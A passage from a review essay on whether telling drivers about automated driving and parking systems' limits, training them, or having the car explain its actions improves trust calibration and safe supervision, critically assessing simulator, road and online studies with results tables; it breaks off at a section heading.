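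The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers analysed each group separately and found a significant dip and recovery only in the group with brief information. But a result that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Comparing the two dips directly, using the published averages and test statistics, gives a p-value of roughly 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 23 participants, a real difference could easily miss that threshold.

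Participants given the full explanation had also practised a malfunction, so either the explanation or the practice might have protected their trust. In the first experiment, everyone had practised a malfunction without hearing the reason for it, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when another one occurred. Practice alone was evidently not enough to protect trust, which makes it more likely that the explanation contributed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

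Expecting an event doesn't always protect trust, though. The first experiment also included take-over requests, which prompted the driver to take control when the car reached a limit. Participants had practised one beforehand. The first request during the drive lowered trust by about a quarter of a point, but trust soon recovered. After a second request near the end, trust fell from 5.99 to 5.50 among people who had met the malfunction and from 5.72 to 5.02 among those who hadn't, and it hadn't recovered by the last questionnaire. It might have recovered on a longer drive, or people may accept one interruption but start to doubt a system that repeatedly needs them to take over.

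### Trust before the first drive

The full explanation of malfunctions did not noticeably reduce trust before the main drive. People who received it averaged 5.19, compared with 5.33 for the others. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that explaining malfunctions will scare drivers away, but the groups were small, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of nearly half a point. A fall of 0.7 would be larger than the dip that the explanation prevented.

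A favourable introduction can raise trust at first use, but this can be dangerous. In another simulator experiment, 40 people read introductory information written either to promote trust in a Level 3 car or to lower it, then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway. Those who read the promotional version reported moderately higher trust, and they looked less at the road and more at a side task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none of those who had read the trust-lowering version. If each group had 20 people, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in only about 2% of experiments.

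Those collisions are good evidence that an introduction affects safety as well as questionnaire answers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of knowing a system's limits, because the researchers designed the two versions to push trust in opposite directions and gave no group a neutral introduction. The published summary also reports that drivers with the promotional version had between 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the car in two harmless situations. Higher trust should make drivers overrule the car less, so this may be an error in the summary.

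Drivers' initial trust also depends on things that have little to do with a system's limits, such as brand reputation. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues gave 519 people online different information about an automated car's reliability and its brand, which had a below-average, average or above-average reputation. They present both kinds of information as routes by which people form trust before using a system. A driver who has read a list of limits may therefore still start out trusting or distrusting the system because of the car's brand.

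In another simulator study, people saw neutral media coverage of automated driving and then experienced it themselves, and neither changed their trust. Neutral coverage may be too general to have an effect, because hearing that automated cars have strengths and weaknesses doesn't tell a driver which situations to watch for.

### Explaining a weak system and a strong one

The comparisons so far have varied the description but not the system. To find out whether an explanation helps people tell a good system from a bad one, researchers have to vary both. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues did this in a simulator at the University of Warwick for *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (2018). They recruited 56 people, of whom 48 finished. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a car that drove itself around the campus, and could stop it with an emergency button.

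Each complete run contained five hazards, including a pedestrian who suddenly stepped in front of the car and a traffic light that the car couldn't detect in fog or rain. The weak system could handle one of the five, and the strong one could handle four. Twenty-one people rode twice with the weak system and 12 with the strong one. Between runs, a researcher read them a script about what their system could and couldn't do.

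The script gave reasons as well as rules. For example, it explained that the camera failed in fog because poor visibility makes images harder to recognise, and it mentioned rain, snow and bright skies too. Khastgir and colleagues hoped that people who understood the reason could predict failures that the script hadn't listed. Similarly, a driver who knows that a parking car's ultrasound can pass over a low kerb might be wary of a low flower trough.

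| Average result | Weak system, before | Weak system, after | Strong system, before | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Needless stops per run | 0.48 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Accidents per run | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Trust rose in both groups, and knowledge accounted for about half of the variance in the analysis, a very large effect. This is the strongest evidence that learning about limits raises trust, because participants heard mostly bad news about the weak system and their trust in it still doubled. For the strong system, the changes in needless stops and accidents were too small to distinguish from chance.

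Participants always received the explanation before the second run, so practice could have produced some of the improvement. To check this, Khastgir and colleagues had 15 other people do two runs without any explanation, and their trust did not change significantly. This is evidence against practice as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because the group was small and each member rode with the weak system in one run and the strong system in the other.

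The two runs are also hard to compare because each ended if there was an accident. All 21 people with the weak system crashed on their first run and rated their trust just afterwards. On the second run, 13 of them avoided an accident, so their higher ratings may partly reflect relief at arriving safely. Knowing the system's limits probably helped them press the button in time, but to that extent it would have raised trust by making the ride more successful rather than by making the system seem more capable. The early crashes also left less time for needless stops on the first run, so the increase in those stops from 0.48 to 2.67 is probably exaggerated.

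Even taken at face value, those extra stops were worthwhile. Participants lost 200 points for a needless stop, gained 200 for a necessary one and lost 10,000 for a crash. Ignoring the few points lost while the car stood still, pressing the button made sense whenever the chance of a crash exceeded about 2%. The weak system failed at four hazards out of five. On average, people using it lost about 440 more points to needless stops after the explanation but saved about 6,200 in crashes.

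The change in the trust ratings is harder to describe as calibration, because the ratings became worse by Lee and See's standard of resolution. Before the explanation, people rated the strong system 22 points higher than the weak one. Afterwards the gap was only 5 points, although the strong system could still handle four times as many hazards.

The wording of the question may explain this. Khastgir and colleagues told participants that trust in the system included believing it would do what its makers advertised. A bad system that behaves as described can score highly under that definition. So a participant might rate their trust at 65% and still keep a thumb on the emergency button throughout, without contradicting themselves.

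Participants also rated how well they felt they could work around the system's limits. That rating rose less, and the change was not statistically significant. Participants complained that the car gave no warnings, and most accidents happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. They knew the car's limits but not what it was about to do, which they could hardly have learned from the script.

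### Does reliance follow the situation?

*The impact of a priori information on drivers mental models* (2024) found a similar pattern. Complete information before the first automated drive supported drivers' reliance on the system but did not affect how quickly or how well they took over. Advance knowledge may help people decide when to rely on a car without helping them respond faster when they suddenly have to take over. The car's cues and the driver's skill both matter at that point.

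Results from first-time users may not hold for experienced owners. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) notes that many studies of the system used people who had never driven with it, so little was known about how experienced users behave. It also states that many drivers have only a rudimentary mental model of the system and trust it too much.

Trust scores can change before behaviour does. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching obstacles such as a broken-down truck. In each session, the first ten videos showed only successes for one group and only failures for the other. Twenty more videos followed, and one, four or six of them ended in failure. Each video paused before the outcome, and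 the students said whether they would take over.

Participants' stated trust quickly came to match the car's accuracy, whichever videos they had seen first, but their take-over choices continued to reflect the first ten videos. This is a reason to be cautious about the quick recovery in the malfunction experiments, which measured trust only by questionnaire. A driver who reports trusting the car again may still brake where it once went wrong.

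The students who had started with successes also agreed with the car more often, where agreeing means taking over when it was going to fail and leaving it alone when it wasn't. They may have judged the car better, or they may just have been more willing to let it carry on. As with the overcautious and over-reliant drivers in the earlier parking example, the rate of agreement alone can't distinguish the two. The car usually succeeded, so somebody who never took over would have been right in 19, 16 or 14 of the 20 videos.

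*Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) describes a distinction aviation researchers make between compliance, which is how operators respond when the automation gives an alert, and reliance, which is how they respond when it gives none. A Tesla driver who takes the wheel at "Take Over Immediately" is complying, and needs little knowledge of sensors to do so. Knowing the system's limits matters when the car fails to detect a post and keeps reversing without an alert.

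Calibration has received less study than the other two outcomes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that earlier work had examined how mental models affect trust and acceptance, but seldom how they affect drivers' performance. Newer research still often focuses on attitudes. For instance, *Learning the Limits* (Schwindt-Drews, Abendroth and Loch, 2026) examines how openness about limits shapes mental models, trust and acceptance of conditionally automated driving. None of these directly shows whether a driver steps in at the right moment.

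### Applying this to parking

The result most likely to carry over to parking is that undisclosed limits reduce trust over time. A buyer told only that the car parks itself is in much the same position as Beggiato and Krems's drivers who were given the idealised description, and may discover the limits sooner. Some older cars failed in perpendicular bays so often that a few shopping trips could reveal the problem. If the model is better at parallel spaces, telling the buyer in advance might prevent the disappointment.

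This protection depends on the driver recognising the failure, which is harder in a parking car than it was in the simulators. The malfunctioning car on the motorway gave a warning and pulled over, but a parking system that overlooks a bay often gives no sign. In that case, an explanation read beforehand can only tell the driver that such failures happen. To recognise a particular failure, the driver would also need feedback at the time.

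Hearing about an automated system's limits may be less alarming when parking than on a motorway, because the car is moving slowly. Walker and colleagues argue that trust depends partly on whether people expect to be able to regain control when they need to, and a driver reversing slowly with a foot over the brake has good reason to expect it. But a late response can still do harm at low speed. In 1.15 seconds, the delay in the experiment with the promotional introduction, a car at 2 mph travels about a metre, which is more than the usual gap to the car behind.

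The findings on attention apply less well to parking. In most of these experiments, drivers had a game or other side task for long stretches, and knowing the system's limits led them to look up at the right times. Automated parking takes under a minute and requires supervision throughout. An informed driver would have to divide attention between places such as the front corner and the rear bumper, and none of the experiments tested whether an explanation helps drivers do that better.

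Parking also combines functions that deserve different amounts of trust. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* warns that a single overall trust rating may hide these differences. A good explanation should make a driver more willing to let the car steer between two parked cars and less willing to rely on it to watch for pedestrians. If the two changes were equal, the overall rating would stay the same even though the explanation had worked.

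The level of trust at first use is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results. Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models*, note that adaptive cruise control has been offered to drivers as a convenience rather than a safety system. Automated parking is also mostly a convenience, and drivers can do without it. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, the drivers who had read about too many problems started with low trust and gained it over three drives, but they made those drives because they had agreed to join a study. An owner who reads that the system may not notice a child can keep parking by hand for as long as they own the car.

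## Which ways of teaching drivers work, and does the effect last?

An owner can learn a system's limits from the manual, a video, a live demonstration or an interactive lesson, or by using the system. Researchers have compared these methods mainly for adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, which steers to hold the car in its lane. Drivers usually learn a lot from less than an hour of teaching, and the format matters less than one might expect. There is much less evidence that lessons change what drivers do.

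### Reading about parking assist, or riding along

One study did teach drivers about parking. In *Driver Understanding of ADAS and Evolving Consumer Education*, McDonald, Reyes and colleagues taught 120 Iowa drivers about five advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) they were unfamiliar with, including a parallel parking assist that only steers. Thirty drivers read an adapted owner's manual. Another 30 sat beside an experienced driver for a 40-minute demonstration and played recordings about each feature's purpose, functions and limits. Two more groups of 30 did both, in opposite orders. Everyone answered the same 22 multiple-choice questions before and after the training.

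| Lesson | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.6 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| Demonstration | 5.9 | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Demonstration, then manual | 6.7 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Manual, then demonstration | 5.8 | 16.9 | 11.1 |

Guessing would have produced about five correct answers, so the drivers started out knowing almost nothing. The gains did not differ significantly between the groups. Drivers who had both lessons finished with nearly two more correct answers than the rest, but some of their visits lasted over two and a half hours, while the shortest visits took about an hour.

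In the Tesla Autopark experiment, by contrast, drivers who saw a demonstration of the feature intervened less at first than drivers who were only told how to use it. The two results are compatible, because watching the car park itself may calm drivers even if it teaches them no more facts than a manual does.

These drivers took the second quiz on the day of the lesson, so their scores don't show how much they would remember later. The parking lesson also set out to teach only two specific limits: the system cancels if the car reverses too fast or if a tyre loses grip. A driver could answer every parking question correctly without knowing that the car may fail to stop for a person at the front of the space.

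### Manuals, summaries and simulators

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan recruited 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping. They split them into three groups of 12 and trained each group for 30 minutes. The first group read extracts from carmakers' manuals, and the second read an illustrated summary on a tablet. The third drove through eight simulated situations that the systems handle badly, such as following a motorcycle that the cruise control may not detect. The researchers tested the drivers again after about a week.

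The table shows the scores the team's statistical model predicts for a middle-aged woman. Men's scores were similar, and older drivers scored five to nine points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

| Lesson | Multiple choice: before | Just after | A week later | True/false: before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 17% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 92% | 89% |
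| Tablet summary | 16% | 83% | 76% | 68% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulator | 24% | 64% | 66% | 64% | 75% | 81% |

All three groups kept most of what they had learned. But they took the last quiz right after a road drive where an experimenter could answer their questions, so they may have learned some of the answers during the drive rather than remembered them.

The evidence for the study's conclusion that the tablet summary is the best method is modest. The tablet group improved more than the manual group on the multiple-choice questions just after training (p = 0.048). A week later the advantage was smaller and no longer significant, and on the true/false questions the manual readers did just as well. The simulator group, who had practised with failures, scored no better than people who had only read. However, a written quiz may favour people who learned by reading, and the study did not test how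 well anyone responded when a system failed on the road.

Text also did well in Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues' (2022) comparison of training formats for adaptive cruise control, where it raised knowledge the most.

On the road, the tablet group switched on lane-keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer and better-informed use, but the count also rises when drivers keep cancelling a system and switching it back on. The tablet group did not keep the systems on for significantly longer at a time, and the researchers did not record whether drivers switched them on at suitable moments. They also did not measure trust or include an untrained group for comparison.

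Drivers who took an interactive lesson did not differ significantly in knowledge, behaviour or attitudes from those who read the manual, in an experiment described in Virginia Tech's *Student's research seeks to educate consumers on driver assistance technologies*. Forty volunteers learned about the cruise control and automatic steering of a 2016 Tesla Model S, either from a section of the manual or from an interactive module on the car's own screens, and then drove on a closed test track. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

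After the drive, many volunteers said they felt more familiar with vehicle automation, but their knowledge had not changed. Alexandria Noble, the graduate student who ran the experiment, suggested that a brief tutorial may not be enough to correct misconceptions and that training spread over time might work better. Merriman, Revell and Plant are more optimistic about online training, which they credit with improving drivers' mental models and behaviour.

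### Getting drivers to take the lesson

People in an experiment read the manual because they are asked to, but owners can ignore it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) therefore examined which lessons drivers would choose to take.

The Foundation's researchers lent participants a Ford Mustang Mach-E for a 107-mile drive and asked them to use its Level 2 system. Nobody told the drivers to use the training materials. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half were invited at set points along the route to play short interactive lessons. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

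More than 80% of the drivers who had the interactive lessons completed most or all of them. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book, probably because the car offered the lessons during the drive, whereas drivers had to stop for the video or pick up the flip-book.

The researchers did not test whether the drivers learned anything. Virginia Tech's result suggests that interactive lessons may teach no better than a manual, but they could still do more good by reaching more people. If each teaches ten facts to anyone who finishes it, and 80% of owners finish the lessons while 20% finish the manual, the average owner would learn eight facts from the lessons and two from the manual. The 20% is invented, and the 80% comes from study participants who had a long drive ahead of them, so real owners would probably finish fewer lessons.

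A demonstration at the dealership would face other obstacles. Owners in the Foundation's focus groups said they preferred to learn in the car, but they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. Staff would also have little time for one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 J.D. Power report in which handing over the car took about 30 minutes, and the salesperson has to cover everything else about the car in that time.

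### Six months of learning by use

Most owners learn by trial and error. In *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) examined how much owners learn this way by following people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Thirty-seven of them completed a quiz six times over about six months. Eight of the 23 questions were about what the system does, and 15 were about its limits. The owners also rated their confidence in their answers.

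| Average result | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about functions | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about limits | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Overall score | 68.6% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

The owners understood the functions almost from the start. They learned something about the limits in the first two months and hardly anything after that. With use, their overall understanding rose by six points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while their confidence rose by 14 points, a change far too large to be chance.

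A third of them, 12 people, ended with weak knowledge and high confidence. Their average score was 67%, slightly lower than in the first week, although their confidence had risen by 18.5 points. The fall in their scores may not be real, because the researchers sorted people into groups by their final results. Anyone who had a bad day on the last quiz was more likely to land in a weak group, which would make that group seem to have declined. The sorting less easily explains the gap between their confidence and knowledge at the end. In *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect*, Carey lists some of the false beliefs that remained, including that the system reacts to traffic cones and works in all weather.

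The researchers compared these owners with two groups from an earlier experiment, reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020). Drivers in its "strong" group scored 93% on the quiz, while the owners scored 75% after six months. AAA therefore advises that new owners need training rather than practice alone.

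But the strong group had an advantage besides training, because the researchers had first sorted people into groups by their reported experience with adaptive cruise control. The strong group then received detailed information about the system's functions and limits, while the "weak" group learned only how to operate it and scored 66%. In *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues attribute the difference to a combination of screening, training and exposure. The new owners had started at about the same level as the weak group, so the comparison suggests that instruction can add something that use does not, but it can't show how many of the extra points came from instruction.

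After the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator in which the cruise control failed to detect a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a vehicle at the edge of the lane. The strong group reacted significantly faster than the owners, but only to the motorcycle. The owners reacted faster than the weak group, but only to the vehicle at the edge of the lane. So the better-informed drivers had an advantage behind the wheel, but a smaller one than expected from the quiz scores. Among the owners, a higher score did not predict a faster reaction, though 27 people may be too few to reveal a link.

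### What drivers don't meet, they don't learn

Owners learn slowly from use, partly because they seldom encounter the rarer limits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) tested this with 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control. Each drove in a simulator four times, about a week apart. One group met only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. After one session, the second group understood the system as well as the first group did after four. The groups were very small, but the result fits Beggiato and colleagues' finding that drivers forget limits they never encounter.

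Using a system can also leave drivers with false beliefs about how it performs in places where they have never tried it. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a working week after two training sessions on operating it. The drivers used Autopilot only on a divided highway. In interviews afterwards, two of nine knew that the car couldn't handle roundabouts, intersections and red lights. Four thought it could handle all of them. The drivers also had the manual, but most hadn't learned this limit from its warnings or from a week of successful highway use.

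Two linked simulator studies of Level 2 city driving showed the effects of such experience. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make five 25-minute drives, one or two days apart. For 22 of them, the system worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached several limits on every drive, and each time it gave a four-second warning and handed over control.

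Trust rose during the early drives and then levelled off. It dipped a little between sessions, but the dips shrank as the drivers gained experience. Towards the end of the fifth drive, the car approached a construction barrier in its lane and failed to slow down or give any warning.

| Response to the failure | System had always worked (22 people) | System had announced its limits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
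| Stepped in only after passing the speed sign before the barrier | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The percentages for late reactions overstate the danger, because a driver who braked just after the sign still had several seconds to spare. The near misses are more worrying, because the drivers could see the barrier clearly and a monitoring system warned them whenever they looked away from the road for too long. The experimenter had also reminded them before every drive that they were responsible for watching the road and the system.

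Drivers who had encountered announced limits reacted significantly faster and trusted the system less, with a score of 3.2 compared with 3.5 on a five-point scale. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering limits calibrates trust. That is plausible, but the two groups took part in separate studies several months apart, and the second group trusted the system less even before its first drive. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have another cause. The faster reactions are the stronger result, because they concern a failure that neither group had seen before.

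### Driving with an expert in the passenger seat

First-hand experience had a better effect when someone explained the car at the same time. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, studied 106 employees of a Dutch government ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. After an introductory presentation, they spent about 20 minutes driving two different cars on public roads. An expert sat beside them, described the functions and prompted them to try each one. The participants rated how far they trusted such a car in 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5, before the drive, just after it and two weeks later.

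| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| A curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| The lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Trust rose for the first two situations, which the cars could handle. The cars sometimes strayed out of the lane in tight curves, could not merge by themselves, and could not be relied on to brake for a deer. Trust fell for those three situations. The difference in trust between ordinary traffic and the deer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and was still 2.35 two weeks later. This is a gain in what Lee and See call resolution, and one of the clearest signs in this research that drivers' trust came to better match what the cars could do. A single overall rating would have missed most of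 this change, because average trust over all 12 situations fell by only about 0.2 points.

Nobody met a deer during the drives, so the drivers must have learned about that limit from the expert or the presentation, or inferred it from the car's mistakes. The study can't separate these influences because every participant had both the experience and the explanation. It also measured only what drivers reported, so it doesn't show whether they would have braked sooner for a deer.

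### A few minutes on parking

These results suggest that a few minutes would be enough to teach a driver where a parking feature works and what it may miss. McDonald and colleagues' demonstration drive averaged eight minutes per feature, including the driving in between. A parking lesson would need more carefully chosen facts than theirs. The most useful are probably that the driver has to watch for people, especially near the front of the space, that the sensors can miss low kerbs and thin posts, and that the brake is the safest way to stop the car. Most drivers would probably remember a list that short for a week or two. It is uncertain how long they would remember it after that, because informed drivers in longer studies, such as Beggiato and Krems's, kept using the system.

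If the lesson included a demonstration, drivers would probably also brake less on their first few attempts. This could matter for owners who would otherwise give up after the first.

A lesson is much less likely to make drivers watch the car more carefully for months. Nkusi and colleagues' participants heard a reminder minutes before each drive, and many still reacted dangerously late. The study had no comparison group without the reminder, so the reminder may have helped a little. It would still be unwise to rely on a tutorial to keep drivers watching.

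Practice will also teach drivers less about the limits of automated parking than about those of cruise control, because many owners seldom use automated parking. Suppose a car mishandles one manoeuvre in 20 because of a particular limit. An owner who parks automatically once a month has only a 26% chance of meeting that limit in six months, compared with 92% for one who does so 50 times in the same period. Occasional users may learn about the limit only from the lesson, and their memory of it will have faded by the time they need it.

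Low speed makes the failures of automated parking safer to demonstrate than failures on the road. The AAA Foundation notes that exposing learners to rare failures on real roads may be impractical or unsafe, but an instructor can put a soft plastic post behind a parking car at little risk. If the car failed to stop for it, the driver would see a limit that might otherwise take years to come up. If the car did stop, the driver might conclude that it always will, so the instructor would need to explain the limit either way.

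The car could give reminders, for example by presenting one relevant limit when the driver starts the feature after a long break. This would spread the training out, as Noble suggests, and reach drivers when they have a reason to listen, but it would not reach the many owners who never use the feature.

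## Does trust improve when the car explains its decisions?

An explanation, such as "Stopping, pedestrian behind", gives the reason for one particular action, unlike a general reminder that the sensors can miss thin posts. In experiments, explanations have sometimes raised trust, mainly when they came before the action. Wrong explanations have lowered it, even when the car drove perfectly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns driving on the road. Two of the studies included parking, but only in video clips, so they can't show how an explanation affects a driver supervising a real car.

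### What the car is doing, or why

A car that is about to brake by itself can announce the action ("Car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these messages with silence in an early simulator experiment on 64 students, divided into four groups. The students drove the car themselves for about half an hour, and it braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker appeared in the road. A voice gave the message about a second before the car braked.

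Students who heard the reason rated the car about 6.1 out of 10 on average for how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed, compared with 5.3 among students who heard no reason. Koo and colleagues treat this score as a measure of trust, but it is a rough one, since a driver can find a car dominant without trusting it.

The messages also seemed to affect how people drove. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, while those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.1 times. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, even of the steering, which was still their job. The evidence that the messages affected driving is limited. Five other measures, including collisions and speeding, showed no significant effect, and with six measures, chance alone would produce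 at least one result this strong about 6% of the time.

Students who heard both parts of the message drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because they had too much to take in during an emergency. Students responded best to the reason alone, so a carmaker that chose its messages based on what customers liked would have picked that instead.

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) also found that drivers in a simulator trusted the car more when a voice told them about the road ahead. Thirty people searched for letters on a touchscreen while the car drove itself. It could not steer round stopped vehicles, so the driver had to take over when it came to one. On one drive a voice reported the stopped vehicles, on another it also suggested what to do, and on a third there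 were no messages. With the messages, people did better at the letter task too. But besides explaining the situation, the messages saved drivers from having to spot the stopped vehicles themselves, which may be why they trusted the car more.

### Before the action, or after it

In Koo and colleagues' study, the voice always spoke before the car braked. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the timing matters by giving 32 people four simulated drives in a car that needed no supervision. Each drive lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events.

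On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained each action within a second afterward. On the remaining drive, the car explained each proposed action and then waited for the person to approve it.

Du and colleagues found that trust ratings were significantly higher when the car explained its action beforehand than on any of the other drives. Explaining afterwards had no measurable benefit. When they averaged the two timings, trust in a car that explained its actions was not significantly higher than trust in a silent one (p = 0.48). The explanations also made no significant difference to anxiety or mental workload.

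However, the drives differed in their events as well as in the timing of the explanation. For instance, the car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained afterwards met a truck that had stopped abruptly. People may trust a car less after a more alarming event, whatever explanation they hear.

The car that asked for permission gave people more control but didn't clearly increase their trust. They rated it as less intelligent than the car that explained its plan and went ahead. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they ranked these two about equally, above the others. Drivers who had to approve every change of direction while parking might have similarly mixed feelings.

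Du and colleagues think timing also explains why explanations did not increase trust in an earlier experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018). Forty people in a simulator experienced three requests to take over control, and half of them also got an explanation for each request. These people felt that they understood the system and the requests better than the others did, but they didn't trust the car more. After a request due to roadworks, their trust fell, while the other group's stayed the same.

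The experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that drivers who feel they understand a system will trust it more. A driver who is told that roadworks caused a take-over request has learned one of the car's limits, and may reasonably trust it less near the next roadworks.

People can also feel they understand a situation when they don't. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of adding information to a take-over request with a request that had no added information. In this online experiment with 225 people, the added information improved subjective ratings, but abstract information did not improve people's measured awareness of the situation.

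### When people want an explanation

A car that explained everything would soon become tiresome, so in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people when they would want an explanation. The participants watched 38 short driving clips, imagined themselves as passengers and rated the need for an explanation from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2 across the clips. People agreed more about the need for explanations in emergencies than in ordinary driving, and participants the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did.

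Clips that showed parking got slightly higher ratings than the rest, but the correlation was only 0.098, so whether a clip showed parking accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. This gives little support to the idea that people especially need explanations during parking, though passengers watching a clip had no reason to wonder whether they should brake.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether explanations increase trust. They asked participants where they would sit in an ordinary car, a self-driving car and a self-driving car that gave explanations. Some chose a different seat when the self-driving car gave explanations, and the researchers interpreted 83% of these changes as signs of relaxation.

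Seat choice is a weak measure of trust because the same move can have opposite meanings. Shen and colleagues sometimes read a move from the front to the back as relaxation, because the back seat is more comfortable, and sometimes as anxiety, because it is safer. During the study, the participants also watched clips instead of riding in the cars, and the clips contained no explanations. There were 18 participants, so 83% may mean as few as five people out of six.

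### When the explanation is wrong

These early experiments did not test wrong explanations, which a real car will sometimes give. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, examined their effect in an online experiment with 232 people, mostly young adults. Each person watched three versions of nine simulated scenes. The scenes lasted 10 to 30 seconds and included parallel parking between two cars and reversing in a car park. The driving was always correct, and only the explanation differed between versions.

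When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version had the right action but gave a cyclist as the reason. In the third, both the action and the reason were wrong, and the car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average result | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
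| Comfort with relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Every difference between the versions was highly significant, and the pattern was similar across scenes. Most strikingly, confidence in the car's driving fell by nearly half, although the driving hadn't changed. Confidence fell further if the announced action would have caused a crash. In parking, announcing a move forwards while the car reverses towards a wall could have a similar effect.

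People's doubts about the driving may have been sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car in ten has poor detection, and that these cars give a wrong explanation 20% of the time, compared with 2% for cars with good detection. After a single wrong explanation, the chance that the car has poor detection rises from 10% to about 53%. But this reasoning only works if the explanations depend on the same detection as the driving. If a separate program writes them and makes its own mistakes, a wrong explanation may not be evidence of how well the car drives.

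The experiment probably exaggerated the effect somewhat, because seeing the same scene three times draws attention to the one thing that changes. Participants rated accurate explanations as more important than the car's driving ability when deciding whether to rely on it, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have contributed to this. The experiment also had no version without explanations, so although it shows that wrong explanations reduce trust compared with correct ones, it can't show whether correct explanations increase trust compared with no explanation.

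The damage seems to have been limited to the particular scenes. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same before and after the experiment, though afterward they felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions.

An owner whose own car gives wrong explanations might be less forgiving. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), an online study, found that trust fell sharply after harsh, late braking and recovered more slowly than it had first grown. People who were sceptical at the start also lost trust faster than confident people. If wrong explanations have a similar effect, they would damage trust most among sceptical drivers, the people explanations are supposed to win over.

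### Detail that exposes mistakes

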